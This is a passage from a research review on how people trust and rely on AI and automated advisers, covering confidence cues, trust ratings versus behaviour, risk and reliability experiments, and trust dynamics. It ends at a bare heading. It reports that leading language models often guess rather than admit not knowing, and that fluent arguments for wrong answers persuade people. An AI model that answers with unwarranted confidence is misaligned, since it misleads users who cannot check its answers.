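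Jones and colleagues' comparison between conversations and hints suggests that fluent argument has a similar effect. Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of people of a false answer when it could argue for it, and 16% when it could only name it. Arguments are a reasonable guide when making them requires understanding the subject, but a language model can argue fluently for either side.

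If AI systems were confident only when they were right, their expressed confidence would be a good substitute for feedback, because users could follow the confident answers and check the rest. But if a system hedges equally often on right and wrong answers, its hedges carry no information about which are right, and users who heed them will reject good advice along with bad. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier research in which hedging made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but did not make people more accurate. In another study in the same review, people accepted more of the recommendations that had high confidence scores, but their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for them.

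Language models' ability to report their own uncertainty is therefore important. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that the confidence models state is useful, but that rewording the request can change it enough to alter a decision based on it. Asking a model the same question several times doesn't solve the problem, because it may repeat the same error. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean, which is one reason to test percentages and simple labels as alternatives.

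Citations are another cue. Opening the source may reveal that an answer is wrong, but some users may take the mere presence of a link as proof. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support.

A system's stated confidence seems to matter less when people see how accurate it is. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence influenced whether people believed an AI's answers were correct, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. This fits the view that correctness matters most, for users who can observe it.

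### How often leading models guess

Users would be spared much of this difficulty if an AI always admitted when it didn't know something. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of whether models do this. Most AI tests don't penalise wrong answers, so guessing can only help, and the paper argues that this encourages overconfidence during training. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers but accepts a refusal to answer. One of its measures, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

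Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives hallucination rates from 22% to 94% for 26 leading models on a new test of accuracy. When the firm Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

The best models now answer many more factual questions correctly, but some still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy. Yet at its highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates cover only the questions each model could not answer correctly,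 not all of its answers, and everyday questions are probably easier than the ones in the test.

A model's guessing rate can matter a great deal to a user who gets no feedback. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One guesses on 59% of the other 40 and gives about 24 wrong answers, so 72% of its answers are right. The other guesses on 4% and gives one or two wrong answers, so about 97% of its answers are right. A user who can't check the answers sees about 84 from the first model and 62 from the second, and may well decide that the first knows more.

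## When trust ratings and behaviour disagree

Trust ratings and reliance don't always change together, so correctness, risk or severity could strongly affect one and only weakly affect the other. In Hoesterey and Onnasch's study, height above the ground changed how much participants checked their aid but not how they rated it. Drivers in the simulator study by Ebinger and colleagues changed both their ratings and their behaviour. Most of the evidence that severity matters consists of ratings, so the view that it matters most depends heavily on how well ratings predict behaviour.

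### How well ratings predict behaviour

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) measured trust and behaviour in the same people. In their first experiment, 72 psychology students steered a ship on a screen to avoid a collision, with advice from an aid called Caskade. It recommended a turn on 32 trials and was wrong on four of them. The students received a score after every trial. At the end, they rated on a ten-point scale how much they had trusted Caskade to give accurate advice.

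The correlation between this rating and compliance, the share of recommendations that a student followed, was 0.45, so trust ratings accounted for about 20% (0.45²) of the variation in compliance. Linear predictions of each student's compliance from the trust rating would have errors only about 11% smaller than guessing the average every time.

Some of that unexplained 80% is noise, because one question and a few dozen decisions are imprecise measures of trust and compliance, respectively. If noise made up 30% of the variation in ratings and 20% of the variation in compliance, the correlation without noise would be 0.45/√(0.7 × 0.8), or 0.60, and the unexplained share would be 64%. The estimate may also rest on fewer than 72 people. Pharmer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.36 between trust and score as not significant, but with 72 people it would be clearly significant. Perhaps only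 30 or so students answered the trust question, in which case the true correlation between trust and compliance could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

In the second experiment, with 56 students and a less reliable Caskade, the correlation was 0.59 among students who saw how confident the aid was and 0.67 among those who didn't. These correlations leave 65% and 55% of the variation unexplained, so the 80% figure does not apply to trust in general.

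In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed earlier studies and found that the average correlation across people between trust in a system and dependence on it was quite low. In experiments that varied a system's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence. Yu's meta-analysis found about the same ratio, although the difference between the two effects there could be due to chance. Trust ratings therefore probably exaggerate how much correctness affects behaviour.

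Behaviour can sensibly change less than trust ratings do. A rating can rise a little with every improvement in an aid's reliability, but the best decision may stay the same. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone and cannot check the advice should follow a 75% reliable aid and a 95% reliable one alike, even though the second deserves a higher rating.

A change in how advice is presented can also affect trust ratings without significantly changing behaviour. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), participants used an aid that was right 87% of the time. Explaining the advice raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7, but did not significantly change how often people agreed with the aid (88% of the time with the explanation and 86% without it).

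### Predicting which students will drop out

Trust and behaviour were less closely related in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, March 2026). The 298 people who completed this online experiment imagined working in a university's student support office. They read about the grades, family background and finances of 15 students, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made predictions and was right about 11 of the 15 students (73%). Participants didn't learn how well they had done until the end.

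About half of them used a one-step workflow, in which they saw the AI's prediction immediately. The others used a two-step workflow, in which they gave an answer, saw the prediction and then gave a final answer. About half of each group also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts about the student that best fitted the AI's prediction.

Trust ratings averaged 3.22 out of 5. People's final answers matched the AI's 73% of the time, and those in the two-step group switched to its answer in 35% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it. Trust ratings had a correlation of only 0.25 with both agreement and switching, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in each.

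Agreement is a particularly poor sign of trust here. People in the two-step group were right 67% of the time before they saw any advice. If their errors were independent of the AI's, their first answers would have matched its predictions 0.67 × 0.73 + 0.33 × 0.27, or 58%, of the time. Switching in 35% of the remaining cases would bring agreement to about 73%, as Spillner and colleagues observed. On this assumption, about four fifths of the agreement would have happened without the AI's advice.

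A designer would also choose a different workflow depending on whether they went by trust ratings or behaviour. Among people who saw explanations, average trust was higher in the two-step workflow, where people answered first, than in the one-step workflow (3.34 versus 3.09). But overall, the two-step workflow raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58%, so someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong predictions would accept about 61%. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found the opposite, that answering first reduces overreliance. The 58% increase is based on only four wrong predictions, so it may not hold for other kinds of error.

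People who felt they knew enough about universities to do the task reported more trust in the AI than people who didn't, but they were no more likely to follow its advice.

### Trust as a link between reliability and behaviour

Spillner and colleagues' participants had nothing real at stake, which may be one reason trust had so little to do with their decisions. Chancey and colleagues studied the role of risk in a 2017 paper, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to warning systems that were 90% or 60% reliable. Some had systems prone to false alarms, and others had systems prone to misses. Half the participants were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group.

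Researchers who study alarms distinguish two kinds of reliance. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) describes them as actively accepting an alert, which is compliance, and passively leaving the automation alone. The false-alarm rate affected whether people responded to an alarm, while the miss rate affected whether they carried on with other work when the system was silent.

The researchers used mediation analysis to test whether reliability affected behaviour through trust. They first estimated how much a change in reliability changed trust (*a*), then how much behaviour varied with trust among people whose systems were equally reliable (*b*). The part of reliability's effect on behaviour that passes through trust is *a* × *b*, and the rest occurs in some other way.

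Trust carried some of the effect of false alarms on compliance. The questionnaire had separate questions about what the system does, how it works and why its designers made it. The result about risk is narrower and concerns trust in the system's purpose, which linked false alarms to compliance only in the high-risk group. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), a dissertation on the same experiment, also reports that judgements of the system's performance came first and influenced the other kinds of trust. The experiment therefore suggests that risk strengthens part of the link between trust and behaviour, but it doesn't establish that trust is irrelevant when the risk is low.

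Earlier experiments that did not vary risk had mixed results. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015) gave 44 people a similar flight task. Trust explained part of the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system, but none of its effect on how fast they responded. In a thesis with the same title, Chancey notes that several studies that took account of the order of events did not find that trust played this role.

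A 2010 experiment did not find it, even though participants could earn a bonus of up to €8. In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey asked 56 people to respond to alarms in a simulated chemical plant while also ordering supplies. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were genuine, depending on the group, and participants could not check them.

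The correlation between how reliable people thought the alarms were and how often they responded was 0.65. Trust in the alarms correlated at 0.30 with perceived reliability and at 0.35 with responding. These three figures are enough to estimate how much of the effect passed through trust. In standardised units, *a* is 0.30, and *b* is

(0.35 − 0.65 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.17

Multiplying them gives 0.05, about 8% of the total effect of 0.65. Wiczorek and Manzey likewise concluded that trust was not the link.

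The payments predict much of what people did. A correct response to a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so if responding took no time, people would gain points on average by responding whenever more than half of the alarms were genuine. Response rates rose sharply between the groups with 50% and 70% genuine alarms, and were above 90% in the two groups with the most reliable alarms. But trust was lowest in the 50% group and somewhat higher when only 10% of the alarms were genuine. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people were rating how predictable the alarms were. An alarm that is nearly always false is predictable, so people can "trust" it in that sense while ignoring it.

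Even a clear mediation result is only moderate evidence that trust causes behaviour. The experimenter controls the system's reliability, so a difference in trust between the reliable and unreliable systems is an effect of reliability. But nobody controls trust, and something else may affect both trust and behaviour. For example, a person who noticed more of the false alarms might give a lower rating and also ignore more alarms, even if distrust itself had no effect. Measuring trust before the behaviour, as the 2010 and 2015 experiments did, makes it less likely that people adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done, but something else may still have affected both. In the comparison between risk groups, a link between trust and behaviour that is significant in one group of 44 and not in another may also be about equally strong in both.

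### The same person before and after an error

Comparisons between people are also less reliable because people use rating scales differently. One person's 3 may express as much trust as another's 4. Studies that follow the same people over time avoid much of this problem, and ratings and behaviour can agree better in those studies.

*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which people did a simulated medical X-ray task with support they believed came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again. Trust formed, declined after failures and recovered afterwards, in both attitude and behaviour. Forgiveness did not depend on the supposed source of the advice.

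The description of the adviser did affect ratings. People rated the expert highest for both trust and reliability, the AI lower and the novice lowest. Rieger and colleagues conclude that people expect an AI to be imperfect, contrary to the older theory that people expect machines to be perfect. But a hospital can't infer from these ratings that its radiologists would reject an AI's advice more often than an expert's.

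Trust ratings may be poor predictors of which of two people will rely on a system more, but better at detecting changes in one person's reliance.

### Developers who use tools they don't trust

Many software developers use AI without trusting it. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* compares two annual surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The share of developers who said they trusted the accuracy of AI fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%.

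The 2025 survey had 49,009 responses. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 47.1% of respondents used AI tools daily and another 17.7% weekly. If the same people answered both questions, then even if everyone who trusted AI used it at least weekly, about 32% used it that often without saying they trusted its accuracy. The Solidity Developer Survey 2025 covered programmers who use Solidity, a language for writing blockchain programs. Of these, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output, so at least 33% must both use and distrust it.

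Use of AI has risen as trust has fallen, but different people answer each year, and recent adopters may be more sceptical than the enthusiasts who started early. The trends therefore don't show that distrust makes people use AI more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) compares users at a single time. Lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI for 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. People who trust AI more thus seem to use it somewhat more often, which fits the weak positive correlations in the laboratory.

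Developers can also use AI while checking its work. Tests catch many coding errors before they do harm, so a programmer may save time with a tool that is often wrong. Some developers check AI's work even though they trust it. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reports that AI agents are among the top tools for writing and testing code, but manual checks still determine what goes into production.

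Stack Overflow's newest survey, from October 2026, had 30,903 responses, but its figures on AI use aren't directly comparable with earlier ones because the question changed. According to Our World in Data, the question used to cover AI tools in the respondent's development process, and now covers AI tools or agents in their role at work. Frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are also more likely to see the survey, so its respondents may not represent developers in general.

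### What a study of practice has to measure

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether more accurate software would make its pathologists less careful. It would need to give some pathologists the current version and others the improved one, then record how often each group accepts a wrong figure and how often each group recounts the cells. The hospital couldn't learn this from a questionnaire or from how often pathologists agree with the software.

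It would also need to know what the pathologists would have decided alone. It could ask each of them for a first estimate, but Spillner and colleagues' results suggest that doing so can change how people treat the advice. Unless the pathologists normally make a first estimate anyway, a separate group working without the software would be a safer comparison.

Recording how long each decision takes is easier than recording what people check, but it is a poor substitute. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats a slow response as a sign that the person wants to evaluate the advice before accepting it, yet the people with more at stake in Johnson's experiment took longer and still followed more wrong suggestions. Trust ratings are still worth collecting, preferably before each set of decisions, because they can help distinguish a pathologist who skips checks out of confidence from one who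 skips them because there are 60 slides left to read.

The stakes have to be realistic too, which is hard to combine with frequent errors. If the improved software is right 95% of the time, a pathologist will see only about five errors in 100 images. The hospital must either run the study for a long time or add errors on purpose, but added errors make the software less accurate than the version it wants to test.

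## Experiments that vary several factors at once

When Gegoff and colleagues raised their software's reliability from 65% to 90%, the effect on trust had a partial eta squared of 0.26. When Hoesterey and Onnasch raised a ramp from half a metre to 70 metres, the effect on checking had a partial eta squared of 0.10. These results don't show that correctness matters more than risk, because the first is for trust that people reported and the second is for their behaviour, the tasks were different, and there is no common scale for comparing 25 percentage points of reliability with 69.5 metres of height. A fair ranking requires at least that both factors vary in one experiment, with the same people, task and measure.

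A factorial experiment combines every level of one factor with every level of the others. It shows how much each factor matters on average and whether the factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of another. Ebinger and colleagues varied risk and errors without combining them. They gave drivers rain and a threat to their pay on one trip and serious steering failures on another, so their results can't show whether a failure reduces trust more on a wet road. Under the checking rule, risk and reliability should interact, because the consequences of an error should matter less as errors become rarer, and not at all if the system is never wrong.

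### Deliveries by machine or by hand

In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) had 43 unpaid volunteers each make 108 decisions about how to deliver a package in a warehouse, a city or a hospital. In the hospital, the package was a liver needed in an operating theatre. Participants could send an automated vehicle or have the package delivered by hand, which always succeeded.

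The screen showed how often the vehicle had failed before, which told participants whether it was 60%, 80% or 100% reliable. It also showed whether valuable goods, people, both or neither were in danger along the route. An adviser, described as an engineer, statistical software or an AI, recommended one of the two options. After each decision, participants learned how much profit they had made and whether anyone had been hurt. Each participant saw all 108 combinations of three reliability levels, four risk levels, three settings and three advisers once.

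| Factor | Share of deliveries given to the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Reliability | 27% at 60% reliability, 45% at 80%, 89% at 100% |
| Risk | 64% with neither at risk, 73% with goods, 36% with people, 42% with both |
| Setting | 56% in the warehouse, 54% in the city, 52% in the hospital |

The three settings had the same game rules and differed only in their pictures. Even so, people used the vehicle slightly but significantly less in the hospital, where some said that small mistakes would have dramatic consequences. The kind of adviser made no difference to how far people said they had followed its recommendations. However, Liehner and colleagues did not vary how good those recommendations were. The reliability in the table is the vehicle's, so the experiment is more about delegating a job than about taking advice.

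Oddly, people used the vehicle more when goods were at risk than when they weren't. Part of the reason may be that the "no risk" condition still involved some risk, since the vehicle itself could be damaged. Participants also said in interviews that they considered damage to property negligible and often took more chances when nothing else was in danger. That explains why the risk to goods didn't deter them, but not why they would use the vehicle more. The difference may also be partly chance. A direct comparison of the two conditions, calculated from the published statistics, would give a *p* of about 0.014, which would not be significant after correction for the six possible comparisons between risk levels.

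### What the vehicle was worth

The payoffs make it harder to interpret the effect of reliability as strong support for the view that correctness matters most. If the vehicle succeeded, it earned a random amount between $2,000 and $5,000. If that amount was $4,000, for example, a 60% reliable vehicle would earn 0.6 × $4,000, or $2,400, on average. Liehner and colleagues alternated between setting the profit from manual delivery 10% above this average and 10% below it.

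| Reliability | Vehicle's average profit | Profit from manual delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2,400 | $2,160 or $2,640 |
| 80% | $3,200 | $2,880 or $3,520 |
| 100% | $4,000 | $3,600 or $4,400 |

When the vehicle was more reliable, both it and manual delivery earned more, so higher reliability gave the vehicle no systematic earnings advantage. Someone who cared only about average profit would have chosen the vehicle about half the time at every level of reliability.

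A preference for certainty could explain part of the difference, because manual delivery always worked and many people would rather have a sure $2,160 than a 60% chance of $4,000. But when the vehicle was 100% reliable, both options were certain, and people still chose the vehicle 89% of the time. If manual delivery paid 10% more in half of those choices, people must have turned down the extra money in almost 80% of that half.

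Many participants probably followed a simple rule, such as using the vehicle if it had never failed, without comparing the profits. They decided in an average of only 3.4 seconds when the vehicle had a perfect record and about 5 seconds when it didn't. The profits were also imaginary, and the instructions had presented automation as a way to save labour and maximise profit. But the preference for reliable vehicles may have been partly rational. The results screen could show a loss, so a failure may have cost more than the missed profit, which would make the unreliable vehicles less profitable than they appear in the table.

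### When the vehicle never fails

Risk and reliability interacted (partial eta squared of about 0.24, calculated from the published *F* value). Liehner and colleagues report enough averages to calculate how often participants used the vehicle when people were in its way and when no one was.

| | 60% or 80% reliable | 100% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at risk | 54% | 97% |
| People at risk | 18% | 82% |

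Putting people at risk reduced use of the vehicle by about 36 percentage points when it sometimes failed and by about 15 when it never did. This is roughly what the checking rule predicts, except that the rule predicts no reduction when the vehicle never failed. Liehner and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought a vehicle with a perfect record could still fail, which is reasonable.

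The interaction also depends on how one measures it. Danger to people raised the share of manual deliveries from 3% to 18% with a perfect vehicle, about a sixfold increase, and from 46% to 82% with an imperfect one, which is less than double. In odds, which statisticians often use for yes-or-no choices, the effect of risk was slightly larger with the perfect vehicle (a factor of 7.6, compared with 5.4). When almost everyone already uses the vehicle, a small change in percentage points can reflect a large change in how people think. Risk therefore changed fewer decisions when the vehicle never failed, but people may not have cared about it less.

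The effect of risk probably includes some reaction to violation severity. If an unreliable vehicle failed with people in its way, participants could learn that someone had been hurt, and an on-screen counter showed the total number of people hurt. By the fiftieth delivery, a participant who avoided sending the vehicle past people might have been responding to the danger shown on the screen or to injuries earlier in the game. Freel and colleagues varied the severity of an error separately from the setting, but their AI made at most one mistake, so its hit rate hardly varied. None of these experiments varies correctness, situational risk and violation severity independently.

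### The range problem

Liehner and colleagues print an effect size of 0.88 for both reliability and risk, which would make the two equally important. That figure can't be right for either of them. It is supposed to be generalised eta squared, a relative of partial eta squared that also counts differences between people as variation to explain. In an experiment like this one it can't be the larger of the two, and the published *F* values give a lower partial eta squared for both factors. For reliability, with *F*(2, 84) = 160.24, it is

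(2 × 160.24) / (2 × 160.24 + 84) = 0.79

The same calculation gives 0.55 for risk and 0.10 for the setting. Generalised eta squared, recalculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is 0.64 for reliability, 0.36 for risk and 0.01 for the setting. On both measures, reliability has the largest effect, followed by risk, and the setting has by far the smallest.

This order depends on the levels the researchers chose. The step from 80% to 100% reliability accounted for 45 of the 62 percentage points between the least and most reliable vehicles. If the experiment had included only the 60% and 80% vehicles, reliability would have changed people's choices by 18 points, less than the 36-point change from replacing goods with people along the route, so risk would have come first. If the researchers had never put people in danger, risk would have changed choices by only 9 points.

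A factor looks stronger when the experimenter varies it more widely, even if participants care about it no more than before. Gegoff and colleagues compared 65% with 90% reliability. If trust rises steadily with reliability, a comparison of 85% with 90% would cover a fifth of that range. The *d* would fall from about 1.2 to about 0.23, and partial eta squared from 0.26 to about 0.013, barely enough to count as a small effect.

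Risk also comes in different kinds. In *All risks ain't the same*, Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025) had 958 people use decision support systems that exposed them to physical, financial or psychosocial risk, each at two levels of severity, meaning the harm that could happen rather than the harm an error had done. More severe risk changed how much advice people took in the financial and psychosocial scenarios, but made relatively little difference in the physical ones. Perhaps even a mild threat to their health made people as careful as they would get. Similarly, Liehner and colleagues found that adding goods to a route that already had people on it made no significant difference. Studies of only physical risk and studies of only financial risk might therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the level of risk matters much.

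### Errors on easy and hard tasks

When people can pay to use a system, researchers can compare the change in their offers with the change in the system's value. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to make ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex.

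Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. People do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth, because bidding less risks missing out at a price they would have been willing to pay, and bidding more risks overpaying.

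In the main experiment, the average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, and each fall was statistically significant. If participants had judged the tool only by the ten diagrams, they would have put its chance of success at 90%, 70% or 50%, making the opportunity worth $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25. That value falls by 20 cents between one error and five, but the average bid fell by only six.

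That weak response may be reasonable. Suppose a participant started with the same belief as the doctor in the earlier example, based on 18 right answers and two wrong ones. Ten more cases with one error would leave the expected hit rate at 27/30, or 90%, while ten with five errors would lower it to 23/30, or 77%. The opportunity would then lose about seven cents of its value, close to the six that the researchers observed. This doesn't explain why the bids were so low to begin with, but participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well.

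Errors on easy diagrams did not clearly lower bids more than errors on hard ones, although the researchers had expected them to be more surprising. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). Participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be did fall slightly more after errors on easy diagrams. In an exploratory analysis, the kind of diagram affected bids among people who had seen five errors and who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

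Another test in the paper compared three errors on easy diagrams with five on hard ones, and the two seemed to put people off about equally. The result would probably have been the same if difficulty made no difference, because the researchers had decided in advance to ignore differences of less than five cents, and two extra errors lowered bids by only two or three cents.

These findings slightly support the view that violation severity matters in its own right. Freel and colleagues' severe errors were probably also surprising, but if surprise has little effect on reliance, harm more likely explains the lost trust. The range problem applies here too, though. The diagrams had between three and seven boxes, and failing to draw three boxes is much less alarming than mistaking a harmless object for a weapon. The errors also followed a pattern that participants could learn, so a tool that failed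 on simple diagrams may have seemed strange but predictable.

### Other combinations of factors

In three of their 2026 experiments with film questions, Marcoccia and colleagues varied whether people had access to an AI and whether money was at stake. They predicted that money would make people more willing to admit ignorance, but that this effect would be smaller if an AI was available. They did not find this interaction in any of the experiments. When reminders of the payments appeared before every question, money raised the share of unanswered questions by 9 percentage points without the AI and by 6 with it.

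This conclusion also depends on the scale. Money roughly quadrupled the share among people with the AI but raised it by only about a quarter among people without it. In proportional terms, this is the opposite of the prediction.

Access to the AI did interact with money in other ways. Money raised people's average confidence from 30 to 38 out of 100 when they had no AI, but made no clear difference when they had one and their confidence was already around 75. In the two experiments with reminders, money increased the share of correct answers only among people with the AI, who could improve by ignoring it. Since the AI was almost always wrong, these experiments can't compare the effect of money with the effect of correctness.

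Shaw and Nave came closer to that comparison in *Thinking fast, slow, and artificial* (2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 people. The puzzles tempted people into an obvious but wrong answer, and hidden instructions made an AI assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with working without the AI, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the AI was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The third experiment gave half of its 450 participants a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback. The bonus and feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

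That is a large improvement, but the bonus and the feedback always came together. Feedback alone had a very large effect in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, so it may account for most of the change. An experiment with four groups instead of two could easily vary the risk of losing money and the chance to discover errors separately.

The effect of an AI's reliability can also depend on which action the payoffs favour. In *Knowing When to Pass* (2024), Elder et al. gave people a betting task whose payoffs encouraged risk-taking, with advice from an AI of either high or low reliability. Higher reliability made people more likely to follow advice to pass on a bet, but not advice to place one. Perhaps they meant to bet anyway, so only advice to pass could change their minds.

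*Trustworthy FinAInce* (September 2026) studied financial advice from AI. The stakes did not significantly change how strongly trust depended on people's judgements of the advice, such as its overall quality and whether it acknowledged risk (*p* = 0.10 after correction for multiple tests). They also did not significantly change what predicted people's intention to rely on the advice (*p* = 0.74).

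Results like these are weaker evidence than they look, because interactions are hard to detect. In an experiment with two factors at two levels each, a main effect is the difference between one half of the participants and the other. An interaction is the difference between two differences, each between two quarters of the participants, and its margin of error is twice as large. Detecting an interaction half the size of a main effect takes about 16 times as many participants as detecting the main effect. An experiment with 300 participants may be big enough to measure the average effect of risk and still much too small to show whether risk matters more when advice is unreliable.

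### A fairer comparison

Researchers could avoid much of the range problem by measuring correctness and risk in the same units. Doubling the error rate raises the average loss as much as doubling the loss from each error, so an experiment could vary each factor by doubling it. The table shows the average loss per piece of advice for someone who never checks it.

| Error rate | Error costs £1 | Error costs £2 | Error costs £4 |
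|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £0.05 | £0.10 | £0.20 |
| 10% | £0.10 | £0.20 | £0.40 |
| 20% | £0.20 | £0.40 | £0.80 |

Suppose a check costs £0.20 and always reveals the right answer. In the three cells where the average loss is also £0.20, checking saves as much as it costs on average. If people check more when 20% of the advice is wrong and an error costs £1, they are giving more weight to correctness. If they check more when only 5% is wrong and an error costs £4, they are giving more weight to risk. Some people might check more in the second case because they especially dislike large losses, but that should matter little with sums this small.

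The same experiment could measure the effect of an error's severity. After each error that a participant failed to catch, a coin toss would decide whether they lost double the amount in the table or nothing. The average loss would stay the same, and participants would know the odds beforehand. After the first such error, half of the people in each cell would have suffered a serious loss and the other half none. Both halves would have seen the same hit rate and would face the same future risk, so any difference in how often they checked the next few pieces of advice would be a reaction to severity.

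Participants should experience either every level of each factor or only one level of each. In the 2017 flight experiment by Chancey, Handley and colleagues, each person used both the more and the less reliable warning systems but faced only one level of risk. People notice a difference more easily when they have seen both sides of it, so this design makes an effect of reliability easier to detect than an effect of risk. In the proposed experiment, each person could face all nine combinations of error rate and cost, but would need enough cases of each to see some errors. At a 5% error rate, 40 cases contain only two errors on average.

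The experiment should also measure more than one outcome, because the factor with the largest effect on one outcome may not have the largest effect on another. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, reliability affected trust, but the more detailed display had no effect on it. The display had a larger effect than reliability on the time people took to reach a correct decision (partial eta squared of 0.15, compared with 0.07).

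Even a perfectly fair experiment would show only how strongly people respond to each doubling of a factor, not how much the factor varies in real life. A factor's overall effect depends on both. A hospital might be choosing between two programs with error rates of 5% and 20%, a difference of two doublings. The harm from an error can easily be a thousand times greater in one job than in another, a difference of about ten doublings. If people responded five times as strongly to a doubling of the error rate as to a doubling of the harm, the two factors would make about the same difference over those ranges.

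## How trust is lost and regained

A large but brief loss of trust may matter less than a small, lasting one. Suppose a serious error lowers a user's trust in a system by 30 points out of 100, and half of the remaining loss disappears each time the user consults the system again. Over all later uses, the loss adds up to about 60 points. If a small drop in reliability instead keeps trust 5 points lower, the total loss exceeds 60 points by the thirteenth use.

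Situational risk lasts as long as a person stays in the situation, and people see a system's reliability in every new piece of advice, but an error happens only once. So if the severity of an error affects trust most, a serious error must cause a loss of trust that later good advice doesn't quickly reverse. However, drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator were already regaining trust ten seconds after a steering failure ended.

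### Trust after every trial

Most researchers measure trust once, at the end of an experiment, so they can't see how it changed. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked for a rating after every trial. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. On each trial, they made a choice, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then marked their trust in the aid on a line, which was scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it erred.

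| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In trials that differed only in whether the aid was right, a failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it (*d* of 0.62 and 0.66 in the two comparisons). At these rates, trust stays level if the aid is right about 75% of the time. Average trust after the last trial was 57 with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on the size of each change, so the 25-point gap probably built up through many small changes, as the least reliable aid failed 12 times and the most reliable failed four times.

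Even a sensible user would react more strongly to failures than to successes, although researchers often call this a negativity bias. The doctor in the earlier example needed nine right answers to make up for one wrong one because the doctor already expected the program to be right 90% of the time. By the same calculation, a failure should count four times as much as a success for an 80% reliable system, and a little over twice as much at 70%, so a ratio of three is not excessive. The ratio didn't clearly depend on the aid's reliability, which seems less sensible, although with 75 people in three groups the researchers could easily have missed a difference.

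The table also contains some evidence about severity. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when people gave up a right answer because of it, and by 3.7 when they kept their right answer (*d* = 0.36). The aid made the same kind of mistake in both cases, but it did harm only in the first. That harm was trivial, since the whole bonus for good performance was at most $5. People may also have resisted the advice when they already trusted the aid less, and so had less trust to lose.

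Newer work uses much the same method. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, people rate their trust from 0 to 10 after learning whether they and the AI were right. Researchers can also infer trust from people's choices. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* modelled people's decisions in a deepfake detection task and concluded that their willingness to agree with the AI changed with their expectations of its ability.

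### A bad start

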